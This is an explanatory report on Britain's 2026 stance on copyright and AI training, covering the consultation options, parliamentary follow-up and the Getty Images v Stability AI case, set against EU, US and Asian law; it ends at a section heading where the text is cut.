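# Britain's March 2026 position on AI and copyright compared with the EU, the United States and Asia

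## What does AI training copy, and which country's law applies?

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, learn from large collections of text, pictures, music and computer code. Authors, publishers and record companies own the copyright in much of that material, which lets them decide who may copy it. Developers have to copy a work to train a system on it, and countries disagree about whether they need the owner's permission. The European Union has an exception, which is a rule that permits a use of copyright works without the owner's permission. It covers training unless the rights holder (the owner of the copyright or a related right) has opted out. Developers in the United States rely on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case. Japan and Singapore have put their own exceptions into law.

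The United Kingdom has no copyright exception that covers commercial AI training. In December 2024 its government proposed one modelled on the EU's. On 18 March 2026 it dropped this as its preferred option and said it would gather evidence and watch other countries before changing the law. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or the March 2026 report, announced this decision and also describes how developers build a model and where they make copies in the process.

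Copies matter because copyright does not restrict reading. In *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* (2013), the leading UK judgment on temporary copies, Lord Sumption observed that someone who reads a pirated book does not infringe copyright, although the seller may. A person can therefore learn from any book without the author's permission. But a computer must store a page to process it, if only for a moment, and UK law treats storage as copying.

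### Where the copies arise

The UK government used the example of a general-purpose model, which a developer trains on a very large dataset and others can adapt to many tasks. Development begins with collecting data. Software called a web crawler visits pages and saves what it finds, and often an outside organisation does the crawling and passes on the results. Common Crawl scrapes billions of websites and hosts the pages. The LAION datasets pair text with links to images, so developers have to download each image from its original location. Some datasets have included pirated material. The Pile, which combined many online datasets, contained a set of pirated books called Books3, and claimants in several American lawsuits have cited its use.

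The developer then downloads the dataset, putting a copy of every work on its own machines, and prepares it for training. Engineers remove duplicates and harmful or low-quality items. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a number, and they may compress images into a form that keeps the main features and discards the individual pixels. These steps can produce further copies on a large scale, many of them temporary. Whether a compressed file is still a copy depends on what it keeps of the original work. In the UK government's example, a heavily compressed drawing of a cartoon mouse remains a copy as long as it keeps the artist's creative choices, such as the particular shape of the features. Lawyers still disagree about whether the most abstract representations keep any such choices.

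During training itself, a text model receives part of a sentence and predicts the next word or a missing one. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, according to how good the prediction was. The computer processes the works again at this stage, which may create more copies. Google told the UK government that the trained model is a network of "learned relationships" between tokens, not a database of works. Others reject that description, and a model can sometimes memorise a work closely enough to reproduce it, as a Munich court found with song lyrics in a case against OpenAI.

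Fine-tuning repeats the sequence on a smaller dataset. A firm building a legal research tool might train a finished model further on legislation and case law, which it has to acquire, download and prepare just as the original developer did with its own material. According to the UK government, this is the most common kind of training in Britain. Many UK developers start from a model built by others in the United States or China, and they tend to be startups or research groups.

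Copying can continue after a model's release. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches an outside source, such as the web or a company's files, and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers a question. If the system downloads those documents in the UK, it copies them. Owners tacitly consent to some of that copying. For example, a person who emails a company presumably accepts that the company will store and search the email.

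### What copyright protects, and where

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the underlying facts, ideas or methods. A journalist may report every fact in a rival's article as long as she does not copy its creative expression. AI developers rely on this distinction, and it has some force for the finished model if the model really holds only patterns. It does not justify the copies made to build the model, because those contained whole works, including their wording. Exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) address this problem by letting people copy protected works to extract the unprotected information in them. TDM is the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data to find patterns, and several laws treat AI training as a form of it.

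Copyright is also territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy decides whether that copy infringes. If an American company downloads an English novelist's book in California, the novelist has to rely on American law. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their general-purpose models outside the UK, usually in the United States. This limited the picture agency Getty Images when it sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. By the time of the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that part of its claim, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The dispute narrowed to whether the finished model infringed once it reached Britain.

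Copyright law is territorial, so a developer can exercise some choice over which country's law applies to training by deciding where to put its computers. Energy prices, computing capacity and the wider regulatory environment also affect that decision. The UK government believes small firms have less of this freedom than large ones because researching and complying with foreign law takes resources.

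Governments are not free to write whatever exceptions they like. Most countries have signed treaties that set minimum standards, and several of these contain what lawyers call the three-step test:

1. an exception must cover only certain special cases;
2. it must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work;
3. it must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rights holder.

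The British Copyright Council told the UK government that a broad TDM exception would fail every part of the three-step test, with or without an opt-out. The EU is also bound by the test but has enacted a general TDM exception. This shows that its legislature believed the test allowed one, which is weaker evidence than a ruling that the exception complies. Sumption explained that, in drafting the EU's rule on temporary copies, the legislature had itself determined which exploitation counts as normal and which inroads on the author's rights count as reasonable. Courts must read that exception narrowly, but a user who meets its conditions does not have to satisfy the test separately. At least for temporary copies, the test therefore restricts lawmakers more than developers.

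### The UK law in force

UK law defines copying broadly. Under section 17 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, copying a text, a picture or a piece of music means reproducing it "in any material form". This includes storing it electronically, even if the copy is transient or incidental to some other use. Downloading a dataset is therefore copying, and the copies made later in preparation and training can count too. The developer then needs a licence or an exception.

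Britain has no open-ended defence like fair use. The closest equivalent, fair dealing, applies only to particular purposes. The version for research covers only non-commercial work, and the Intellectual Property Office's guidance *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) warns that copying a whole work would not generally qualify. Developers have pointed to two other provisions.

One exception, in section 28A of the 1988 Act, covers temporary copies. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an integral and essential part of a technological process, and have no independent economic significance. Its sole purpose must be to enable either a lawful use of the work or its transmission in a network by an intermediary. The exception does not apply to computer programs or databases, so a developer training on a web crawl cannot rely on it for any programs the crawl contains.

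Sumption's judgment concerned Meltwater, a service that searched newspaper websites for keywords and sent its customers headlines and short extracts. The question was whether customers needed a licence merely to view the results on Meltwater's website. He concluded that the exception covered the copies a browser makes on screen and in its cache, and proposed asking the EU's Court of Justice to confirm the point before the court made any order. Nobody disputed that customers needed a licence to download or print the material. The exception depends on whether a copy disappears automatically when the process ends or stays until somebody decides to delete it. A training dataset on a company's disks falls outside the exception because engineers clean it, reuse it and keep it for as long as they please.

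A developer might try to avoid the problem by deleting each copy immediately after use. In *Infopaq*, a Danish case that Sumption discussed at length, a media-monitoring firm scanned newspaper articles, converted the scans into searchable text, and extracted each keyword with the five words on either side. The Court of Justice accepted that the exception might cover all of those copies if the system deleted them without human intervention, though it could not cover the final printout. By the same reasoning, a developer whose software fetched a page, used it to adjust the weights and immediately deleted it would have a better case than one who stored a dataset. The copying would still have to meet the condition about economic significance. In a second *Infopaq* ruling, the court held that copying fails this condition if the copier is likely to profit from exploiting the temporary copies themselves.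 A rights holder would argue that a saleable model is such a profit, and the developer would reply that the money comes from the model, not the copies. No UK court had settled the matter by March 2026. The Getty judgment was the country's first on copyright and AI training, but Getty had dropped its training claim before the court ruled. The exception looks like a weak defence for training as developers ordinarily do it, with a stored dataset.

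The other provision, section 29A of the 1988 Act, is a TDM exception that Parliament added in 2014. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". They must acknowledge the source unless that is impossible. Lawful access means permitted access, such as through a subscription or a freely available web page, though rights holders and researchers dispute its exact limits. Any contract term removing this right is unenforceable.

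That helps universities but is of little use to businesses. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* guidance tells its researchers that the exception does not cover any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose. A company also cannot have a university assemble the dataset and hand it over, because section 29A makes it an infringement to transfer the copies, or use them for anything else, without the copyright owner's authorisation. The law is less clear when researchers train a model under the exception and a business later sells the model without using the copies. The publisher RELX asked the UK government for guidance stating that the developer would need licences before commercialising the model, which suggests the statute is open to argument.

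*Fair dealing v fair use*, by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, notes that the UK research exception has been limited to non-commercial research only since 31 October 2003, when the law changed in response to an EU directive. Before then, the exception was available more generally. The firm asked whether Britain might reverse the change after Brexit, but Britain has not. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, complained in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take.

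### An invented London developer

To compare the countries' laws, suppose that a hypothetical company of 15 people in London wants to train a text model and sell access to it. It has collected 10 million freely accessible web pages. Of these, 3 million carry a machine-readable refusal, a notice against AI training that software can detect, for example in a robots.txt file, where a website posts instructions for crawlers. The company has also bought and scanned 20,000 printed books and copied 50,000 more from a pirate site. It holds no licences, and it does all of the copying and training in London.

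Under current UK law, the company very probably infringes copyright with all three kinds of material. The exception in section 29A does not apply because the company's purpose is commercial. The exception in section 28A almost certainly does not apply either, because the company stores its files until it chooses to delete them.

Some of the web pages will be out of copyright or under an open licence, and the company may use those if it keeps to any licence terms. Wikimedia, for example, told the UK government that developers could use its material for machine learning but that attribution was a core principle of its licences. For the remaining pages, the 3 million refusals make little difference, because Britain has no exception that allows copying unless the owner opts out. The owners of the other 7 million pages have not given permission by staying silent. The company could argue that anyone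 who posts a page openly gives an implied licence to copy it. An open page does invite people to browse, but building a commercial dataset is very different from storing and searching an email that someone has sent you. The argument would have almost no chance of succeeding for pages with a refusal.

When the company buys a printed book, it owns the paper and is free to read it. Scanning the book makes a new electronic copy, and section 17 applies to that copy even if the company obtained the original honestly. The pirated books are the clearest example, because downloading them infringed copyright even though reading them would not have.

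The source of the books would matter more if a university laboratory did the same work as purely non-commercial research. The laboratory could probably rely on section 29A for the open web pages and the purchased books, but it would struggle to do so for the pirated ones because it would have to show lawful access.

To train lawfully in London, the company needs permission for most of the roughly 10.07 million works, and a single work may have several owners. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, told the UK government that its smaller members already find it hard to get data at scale. The company could instead rent computers abroad and do the crawling, downloading and training there, and that country's law would govern those copies. UK law would still govern the 20,000 scans, because the company made them in London.

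## What did Britain decide in March 2026, and what has it done since?

British governments have twice proposed, then backed away from, an exception that would have helped the London company. In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced that anyone with lawful access to a work would be able to mine it for any purpose, including commercial AI training. Rights holders could have charged for access but could not have opted out. Musicians, publishers and other creative businesses objected, and in February 2023 a minister told MPs that the plan would not go ahead.

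The government's Intellectual Property Office then brought AI firms and rights holders together to write a voluntary code of practice, meant to help developers get access to copyright works while protecting the owners. In February 2024 ministers conceded that the group could not agree on one.

Labour, which won the general election in July 2024, proposed a compromise in the UK government's consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government wanted rights holders to control the use of their work and be able to charge for it, and it wanted developers to have easy and lawful access to large volumes of online content. It also wanted more openness about what models are trained on. The first two aims are in tension, and the proposed opt-out was an attempt to serve both.

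### The four options

The consultation offered a choice between the existing law and three alternatives.

| Option | Law | Result for the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0: do nothing | Stays as it is | Needs licences for nearly everything it copied |
| 1: strengthen copyright | Developers need a licence in all cases, and rights holders get more help to enforce this | Needs the same licences, and may have to disclose its sources |
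| 2: broad exception | Anyone with lawful access may mine works for any purpose | May use all 10 million web pages and the 20,000 purchased books |
| 3: exception with opt-out | As option 2, unless the rights holder has opted out; developers must be more open about their sources | May use the 7 million pages without a refusal, and any purchased books whose owners have not opted out |

The 50,000 books from a pirate site would almost certainly have stayed off limits under every option, because even the broad exception required lawful access.

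Options 0 and 1 differ less than their names suggest, because UK law already requires a licence for most commercial training and option 1 could add few new rights. Its supporters mostly wanted help using the rights they already had, above all a duty on developers to disclose what they trained on. The consultation also asked whether to clarify the two existing exceptions, for temporary copies and for non-commercial research, and what to do about models that developers train abroad and then offer in Britain.

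The UK government preferred option 3, but the option's effect depended on how many rights holders would opt out. The government said that if most valuable works were opted out, a developer training a general-purpose model in Britain would run short of material and have to buy licences, much as it does now. It also said that if opting out proved difficult, or if copies of works sat on websites their owners did not control, few works would be protected in practice and option 3 would resemble option 2. Rights holders would then be trying to sell licences for material that developers could use for free.

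Several large AI firms expected the first outcome and many creators expected the second, so both groups opposed the proposal. The government could not say which forecast was right. In the invented company's collection, 30% of the web pages carry a refusal, but that figure alone would not show who was right, because the government expected owners of high-value works to opt out more often. The 3 million missing pages might be worth more for training than the 7 million that remain.

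### How Parliament forced a report

While the consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was passing through Parliament. Most of it had nothing to do with AI training, but members of the House of Lords, led by the crossbench peer and film director Beeban Kidron, tried to use it to make AI firms disclose the copyright works they used. The Commons rejected the amendments, and the Lords repeatedly sent back new versions. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained, the government got the bill passed by promising a report and an economic impact assessment within nine months of the bill becoming law.

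Those promises became sections 135 and 136 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 135 required the impact assessment, which had to cover the effect of each option on copyright owners and AI developers, including individuals and small firms. Section 136 required the report, in which ministers had to "consider and make proposals" on technical standards, access to data, disclosure by developers, licensing and enforcement, taking account of systems developed abroad. The Act did not oblige them to change the law. Some peers had wanted a disclosure duty in 2025, but the Act only required the government to set out its views on one, which it did in 2026.

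### What the consultation responses show

The UK government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. Option 1 had the support of 81% of respondents, option 0 had 10%, and option 3, the government's own plan, had 3%. Option 2 had the least support. Options 0 and 1 would both have left Britain without a broad exception, so about 91% of respondents opposed creating one.

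Three months earlier, the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), which section 137 of the Act required, had put support at 88% for option 1, 7% for option 0, 3% for option 3 and 0.5% for option 2. These figures differ somewhat from the March ones because they covered only the online survey, whereas for the March figures officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had replied by email.

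By a rough calculation, email respondents split about evenly between options 0 and 1, while online respondents preferred option 1 by more than twelve to one. If each percentage is a share of all the responses in its group, option 1 had about 8,900 supporters online and 9,330 in total, which leaves about 430 emails. The same calculation gives about 440 emails for option 0, although rounding could move either number by 100 or so. Many supporters of option 1 also wanted to keep copyright law as it was, which makes the difference between the two groups less important. An email that praised the existing law and asked for better enforcement could reasonably have been counted under either option.

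The template replies are a more serious reason for caution. More than 3,000 responses, which the UK government described as just under a third, used letters or survey answers that campaigning organisations had written and circulated, and officials counted each one separately. But the templates alone cannot explain the result. Even if there were 3,800 of them, about the most that "just under a third" allows, and every one chose option 1, that option would still have had about 72% of the remaining responses.

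A bigger limitation is that respondents chose whether to take part. A novelist who fears that a chatbot will compete with her books has a stronger reason to fill in a long government survey than an accountant who might benefit from a better chatbot and may never hear that the survey exists. The UK government acknowledged that the AI users who replied might not represent all the sectors that use the technology. Counting responses also gives one illustrator the same weight as techUK, which replied on behalf of many companies. Most respondents in the technology sector favoured options 2 and 3.

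The percentages are therefore good evidence that the opt-out had very few committed supporters and that creators cared enough to organise against it, but poor evidence of public opinion and no evidence of how an exception would affect the economy. The written answers are more useful because they contain the practical objections. The Intellectual Property Office had about 80 officials and analysts read them, without using AI, after the government promised that a human would read every response. Respondents came close to agreement on one subject, with over 90% of those who answered the question saying that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. AI firms accepted the principle but wanted summaries and voluntary commitments, while creators wanted detailed lists and a legal duty.

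### The decisions of 18 March

The government dropped its preferred option and did not choose another. In the March 2026 report, it wrote that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The UK government's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, went slightly further and confirmed that the government "no longer has a preferred option". Neither sentence permanently rules out an opt-out. The government also declined to pursue option 2 "at this time". It saw no need to narrow the existing exceptions because it did not consider them a significant obstacle to licensing.

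The UK government kept two other ideas for further study. The more popular was a focused exception, which would permit data mining only for particular purposes such as scientific research or online safety. A laboratory might fine-tune a model on research papers to look for new medicines, or a safety team might train software to detect harmful content. The government suggested that such an exception could exclude models whose output competes with the works they learned from, and could make clear that pirated copies do not count as lawfully accessed. It expected British researchers and small firms to benefit more than the large developers of general-purpose models. The example developer would gain little, because a focused exception would probably not cover the general text model it wants to sell.

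The other idea was a broad exception with compulsory payment. Developers could train on anything they had lawfully accessed, without asking permission, but would have to pay through a statutory licence or a levy. India was considering such a scheme. The government doubted that all sides would accept any rate as fair, and noted that many rights holders and developers would rather negotiate exclusive deals.

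The government agreed with creators that the lack of transparency about AI training is a problem, but it did not go as far as they wanted to fix it. UK law does not require developers to publish anything about the copyright works they trained on, so an author may have a good legal claim and never discover it. The government proposed to develop best practice with industry and to monitor the effects of disclosure rules in the EU and California. It said this work would inform any future legislation, but it did not commit to legislating.

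The UK government took a similar approach to technical standards, choosing to encourage tools that the market was already producing and to keep the case for regulation under review. Website owners already use robots.txt and similar tools, but the government found that these did not meet every rights holder's needs and that compliance was a problem. Some respondents complained of "stealth crawling", in which an operator uses unlabelled crawlers to get around a block.

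The government decided not to intervene in licensing for now. Deals between AI firms and rights holders were increasing, and many respondents from the creative industries did not want the state to set terms. They wanted disclosure rules, which they expected would lead developers to negotiate. The benefits of licensing had so far been uneven. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it, while the Association of Independent Music said that very few smaller AI developers had approached independent labels. But the government did promise to set up a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material, and had already started a pilot with public institutions.

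The proposals on enforcement were the vaguest. The government would look for barriers that stop people from using their rights, and would consider giving a regulator a role in overseeing transparency duties if Parliament passed them.

The government proposed no change to copyright law for models trained abroad. Some rights holders wanted every model on sale in Britain to comply with British copyright law, wherever it was trained. The government feared that such a rule would lead some providers to withdraw their models or delay new ones, which would hurt ordinary users and the British startups that build on those models. It left the question to the courts, where Getty's case against Stability AI was under appeal.

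Although the report was about AI training, its clearest proposal for legal reform concerned what AI systems produce. The 1988 Act gives copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. The government found no evidence that this protection was still valuable and proposed to abolish it, while keeping protection for people who create works with AI's assistance.

### The case for waiting

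The government gave three reasons for delay, some better than others: the two sides disagreed, the evidence was weak, and the law in other countries was unsettled.

Creators and AI firms clearly lacked consensus, which was also why the code of practice had failed in 2024. They disagree about whether developers should need permission at all, and more meetings are unlikely to change that, so ministers who wait for agreement on this point may wait indefinitely. Agreement is more realistic on narrower matters, such as what a disclosure should contain.

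The argument from weak evidence is stronger. The UK government did not know how much AI investment a new exception would attract, or how much the wider economy would gain from it. It was also unsure how copyright affected the use of AI, especially as autonomous agents spread, and it knew little about the terms of licensing deals because companies seldom publish them. Waiting will not fill these gaps unless somebody collects the data, some of which should be obtainable. The EU already has an exception with an opt-out, so officials could study how many European rights holders opt out and how developers respond. The forecasts for option 3 lacked this information.

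The third reason is the most convincing, because the value of a British exception depends on what other countries allow. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in American courts, most of them about fair use. The EU's Court of Justice had yet to rule on a question about the European exceptions, and the EU's disclosure rules had only just taken effect. If American judges approve most training, a British exception would offer developers little that they cannot already get in the United States. If developers lose a series of cases there, an exception would make Britain more attractive to them, but it would also cost rights holders more, because they could otherwise expect to sell more licences. In March the government expected the position in the United States and the EU to become clearer within a year.

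While ministers gather evidence, however, option 0 remains the law. The UK government counted Britain among the countries that protect rights holders more and leave AI developers less room. This is hardest on small British companies, because they find it more difficult than large ones to move their training abroad. The announcement did not change the example developer's position.

Creators kept the law that most of them had asked for but did not get the disclosure duty that would help them enforce it. The uncertainty may also affect licence prices, because a developer negotiating in 2026 knows that Parliament might later make the licence unnecessary. During the consultation, the Society of Authors complained that talk of reform was already damaging the market.

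The government's other AI policies fit awkwardly with this. It told Parliament that Britain must be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". It promised £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to build British AI businesses, and £1 billion for public supercomputers that academics and small firms could use free for AI work. A company that trains on a supercomputer in Britain makes its copies in Britain. The state may therefore give the example developer free computing time while the law forbids the developer to use most of its data. The law firm Pinsent Masons read the March announcements as a change of emphasis, away from training models in Britain and towards developing and adopting systems that use models trained elsewhere. That would make the policies more consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the call for Britain to be an AI maker.

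### From March to December 2026

The written statement had promised four pieces of work. The government would:

- consult in the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance;
- set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn;
- review the tools that creators can use to control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data;
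- form a working group on how independent creators and small creative organisations can license their work.

Only the first two had dates, and none of the four involved a new exception. In May the government replied to a House of Lords committee that had also examined AI and copyright. According to the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the government had no current plans to amend copyright law and still expected to consult on digital replicas that summer.

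Andy Burnham then became Prime Minister, and in July Kanishka Narayan became the first minister for AI to attend Cabinet. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* pointed out that the announcement did not mention intellectual property. In *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, Baroness Keeley (2026), a peer from Burnham's own Labour Party, pressed him to act.

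The reorganisation made it harder to tell who was in charge. The science department, the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office had run the consultation together. There was now a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the culture department had added "Digital" to its name. The address on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the chair of the science committee, shows that Narayan had a post in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. When Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair about AI regulation on 23 September, he called the safety and security of the British people the "overriding priority" and did not mention copyright. The exchange was about regulation in general, so he had no particular need to, but the letter gave creators no sign that he considered copyright his responsibility.

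On 27 August the new business department replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a statutory duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they use in training, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition had passed 10,000 signatures, the number at which the government has to respond. The department said that officials were studying what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, and that the review of creator control would consider a statutory duty among other proposals. The reply left legislation possible, as the March report had, and gave no date for a decision. The department also repeated that the government would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

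By the autumn the first promise was overdue. In September Dinenage, the chair of the Commons culture committee, said in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that the depth and breadth of creators' concerns had been striking, and that her committee's job was to "hold the Government's feet to the fire". On 13 October she wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, with six questions. She first asked which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas would begin, whether the labelling taskforce was making progress and would still report in the autumn, and when the review of creator control would appear. Her other two questions were about creators' interests in the government's AI strategy and support for collective licensing, in which one body grants licences on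 behalf of many copyright owners.

The House of Commons letter asked for answers by 30 October. By early December there was no sign of a published reply, or that the consultation on digital replicas had opened. Ministers may have been working in private, and a change of Prime Minister is an ordinary reason for a missed deadline. But the March policy depended on gathering evidence and then acting on it, and almost nine months later it was unclear who would do so.

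Meanwhile, Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 11 November the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office published *A quick guide to protecting your creative work* (2026), which advises self-employed creatives on their existing rights.

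## Can a model trained abroad be offered in Britain?

Large developers train their general-purpose models outside the UK, so British rules on training apply to few of the models that people in Britain use. British law could still affect those models when they are offered in Britain. If a developer needed permission from British rights holders before offering a model trained in California, it would gain little by training abroad. Otherwise, strict British rules would mainly affect companies that train in the UK.

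The 1988 Act has no provision specifically for imported AI models. Rights holders have instead relied on secondary infringement, which is liability for importing, possessing or dealing in infringing copies made by someone else.

### How secondary infringement works

Suppose that a printer abroad produces 5,000 unauthorised copies of an English novel and a London wholesaler imports them. The wholesaler has copied nothing, and UK law does not cover the printing. Secondary infringement lets the author sue the wholesaler anyway. The author has to prove four things:

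1. The wholesaler did something that section 22 or 23 of the Act forbids. Section 22 covers importing, except for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers acts such as possessing in the course of business, selling and distributing.
2. The thing imported or sold is an "article".
3. The article is an "infringing copy", as section 27 defines it.
4. The wholesaler knew this or had reason to believe it.

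The word "article" plainly covers a book, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered a model, because a model is a file of numbers that a customer may download without receiving any physical object.

Goods made in Britain are infringing copies if making them infringed copyright. Under section 27(3), imported goods are infringing copies if making them in Britain would have infringed, so it is no defence that they were made lawfully abroad. If this test applied to the whole process of training, a developer would gain nothing in Britain from winning a fair-use case in the United States or complying with Japan's exception. Britain has no exception for commercial training, so the same training would nearly always infringe if done in Britain.

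A company that copies a work itself can be liable even if it made an honest mistake, but an importer or seller is liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the article was an infringing copy. The fashion retailer Shein failed on this point in 2026 when it sued its rival Temu over product photographs. According to 11 South Square's *(1) Roadget Business PTE. Ltd (2) Shein Distribution UK Ltd v Whaleco*, a case note from a barristers' chambers, the judge found that Temu did not know enough about the photographs' status.

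An AI developer usually knows what training data it collected, so it would struggle to claim otherwise. A startup that downloads another firm's model may know only what that firm has published about the data, which may be very little. A detailed letter from a rights holder could give the startup reason to believe that the model infringes, but the rights holder would first need to find the evidence.

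### Getty Images v Stability AI in the High Court

Getty licenses photographs, video and illustrations. It alleged that Stability had taken millions of them from its websites without consent to train Stable Diffusion. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, on the legal blog TechnoLlama, points out that Stability is a UK-registered company founded in 2019. But its UK registration did not establish where it had trained the model.

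The judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), followed a trial in June 2025. Getty had originally made several claims:

- Stability copied its pictures during training;
- the model reproduced some of them in its output;
- Stability infringed Getty's rights in its database;
- the finished model was an infringing copy, so that importing and distributing it was secondary infringement;
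- some generated images carried Getty's trade marks, because the model had produced imitations of its watermarks.

Shortly before closing submissions, Getty abandoned the first three claims, which concerned training, output and database rights. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Stability had blocked the prompts that allegedly produced infringing images, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on the output claim. The database claim depended on the other two, so Getty dropped it too.

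Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later formally dismissed these claims. Her ruling on the final order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), required the order to record that Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions and then dropped them. She wanted to prevent anyone, in Britain or elsewhere, from suggesting that the court had decided them. Stability therefore cannot cite the case as a finding that its training was lawful.

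The secondary infringement claim went ahead on the unusual argument that section 27(3) covered Stable Diffusion because nobody could have produced the model's weights in Britain without infringing Getty's copyright in the process. Getty did not claim that the model was a copy of its photographs or contained any, and argued that section 27(3) did not require this. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Getty treated downloading the model in Britain as importing it, and offering it through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, as distributing it.

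Stability argued that an article had to be a physical object and that something could not be an infringing copy unless it was a copy, according to *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), an analysis by the intellectual property law firm Carpmaels & Ransford. Smith rejected the first defence and accepted the second. She held that an article could be intangible, so a model could qualify, even one trained abroad. But Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's works and never had. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law, quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

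She reads sections 22 and 23 as covering trade in copies, so they do not apply to an article that is not itself a copy, even if making it involved infringement. By the same logic, a translator who learned French from a pirated textbook could sell her translations without selling copies of the textbook. Getty responds that section 27(3) requires a court to examine how the article was made.

The UK government accepts that, despite the ruling, a court could decide differently on another model if the claimant shows that it contains copies. The Munich court found memorised song lyrics in OpenAI's models, and the Publishers Association told the UK government about a model that had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. But such evidence helps only the owners of those works. A photographer would have to show that the model had retained her own pictures, out of perhaps billions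 used in training.

Getty won a limited trade mark claim over older versions of the model, but it had to pay 69.4% of Stability's legal costs, including almost £4.4 million on account, according to Popple and Acton (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing. Few freelance photographers could risk having to pay that much.

### What the Court of Appeal has to decide

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. The High Court said the appeal had a real prospect of success and raised a "novel and important" point that no court had considered before. Pinsent Masons reported that the Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026. By early December there was no sign of a judgment. Popple and Acton estimated that the court usually takes one to two months to decide after a hearing, so a decision could come between mid-December and mid-January.

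The main issue is whether an article can be an infringing copy if it does not contain a copy of the work and never has. Getty relies on the wording of section 27, which defines "infringing copy" by how an article was made, without expressly requiring the article to be a copy. Getty argues that Smith created this requirement by borrowing the meaning of "copy" from section 17, which deals with a different kind of infringement. It also argues that she defined "making" too narrowly by considering only the final weights and ignoring the development that produced them.

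Getty also argues that the trial judge misapplied *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about games consoles. The judge in that case treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the short time that it held a copied game. That helps Getty show that an infringing copy can be temporary, but the chip did hold the game, and Getty has conceded that Stable Diffusion never held its photographs.

Stability argues that an "infringing copy" must, as the term suggests, be a copy. Getty's interpretation could also extend well beyond AI. Popple and Acton warned that an article might count as an infringing copy whenever an infringing work had contributed to its production at any stage. A software company could then face a claim over its program because its engineers had consulted a pirated manual, although the copyright owner would still have to prove knowledge. Popple and Acton thought the law could be argued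 either way.

They also expected Stability to argue again that an article must be physical, and thought the Court of Appeal might agree. Stability could then win for a different reason from the one Smith gave.

The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened in the appeal to address offshore training. Record companies face the same difficulty as Getty, because when a developer copies their recordings abroad, their best claim in a British court may be over the finished model.

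The result also depends on whether customers download a model's weights or pay to use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Popple and Acton noted that Stability's web-based version ran on servers outside the UK, so its weights were never imported. They presumed that this version would not infringe even if Getty won, although Getty might find an argument that it did.

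| Possible ruling | Model downloaded in Britain | Model used from a foreign server |
|---|---|---|
| An infringing copy must contain a copy, as the High Court held | Secondary infringement only if the model contains copies and the supplier had the required knowledge | Probably no secondary infringement |
| An infringing copy need not contain a copy | Secondary infringement is possible for most models trained on unlicensed works, if the supplier had the required knowledge | Probably no secondary infringement |
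| An article must be physical | No secondary infringement, even if the model contains copies | No secondary infringement |

Even under the last of these rulings, memorisation could lead to liability. Downloading a model that contains a novel makes a new copy of the novel in Britain, and the copyright owner could sue over that copy under section 17 without having to prove knowledge of the infringement.

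A victory for Getty would threaten models with downloadable weights, which startups and researchers adapt on their own machines, but probably not the closed models that large companies run on servers abroad. A London startup that downloaded a model would itself be an importer. Developers would also have a reason to keep their servers out of Britain.

The appeal will not settle whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim, or whether Stable Diffusion stores copies, because Getty never claimed that it does. It also does not concern a model's output. According to the UK government, if someone in Britain asks an AI service to reproduce an artist's work and it does so without a licence, both the user and the provider may infringe copyright, wherever the provider trained the model.

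### The proposal for a market-access rule

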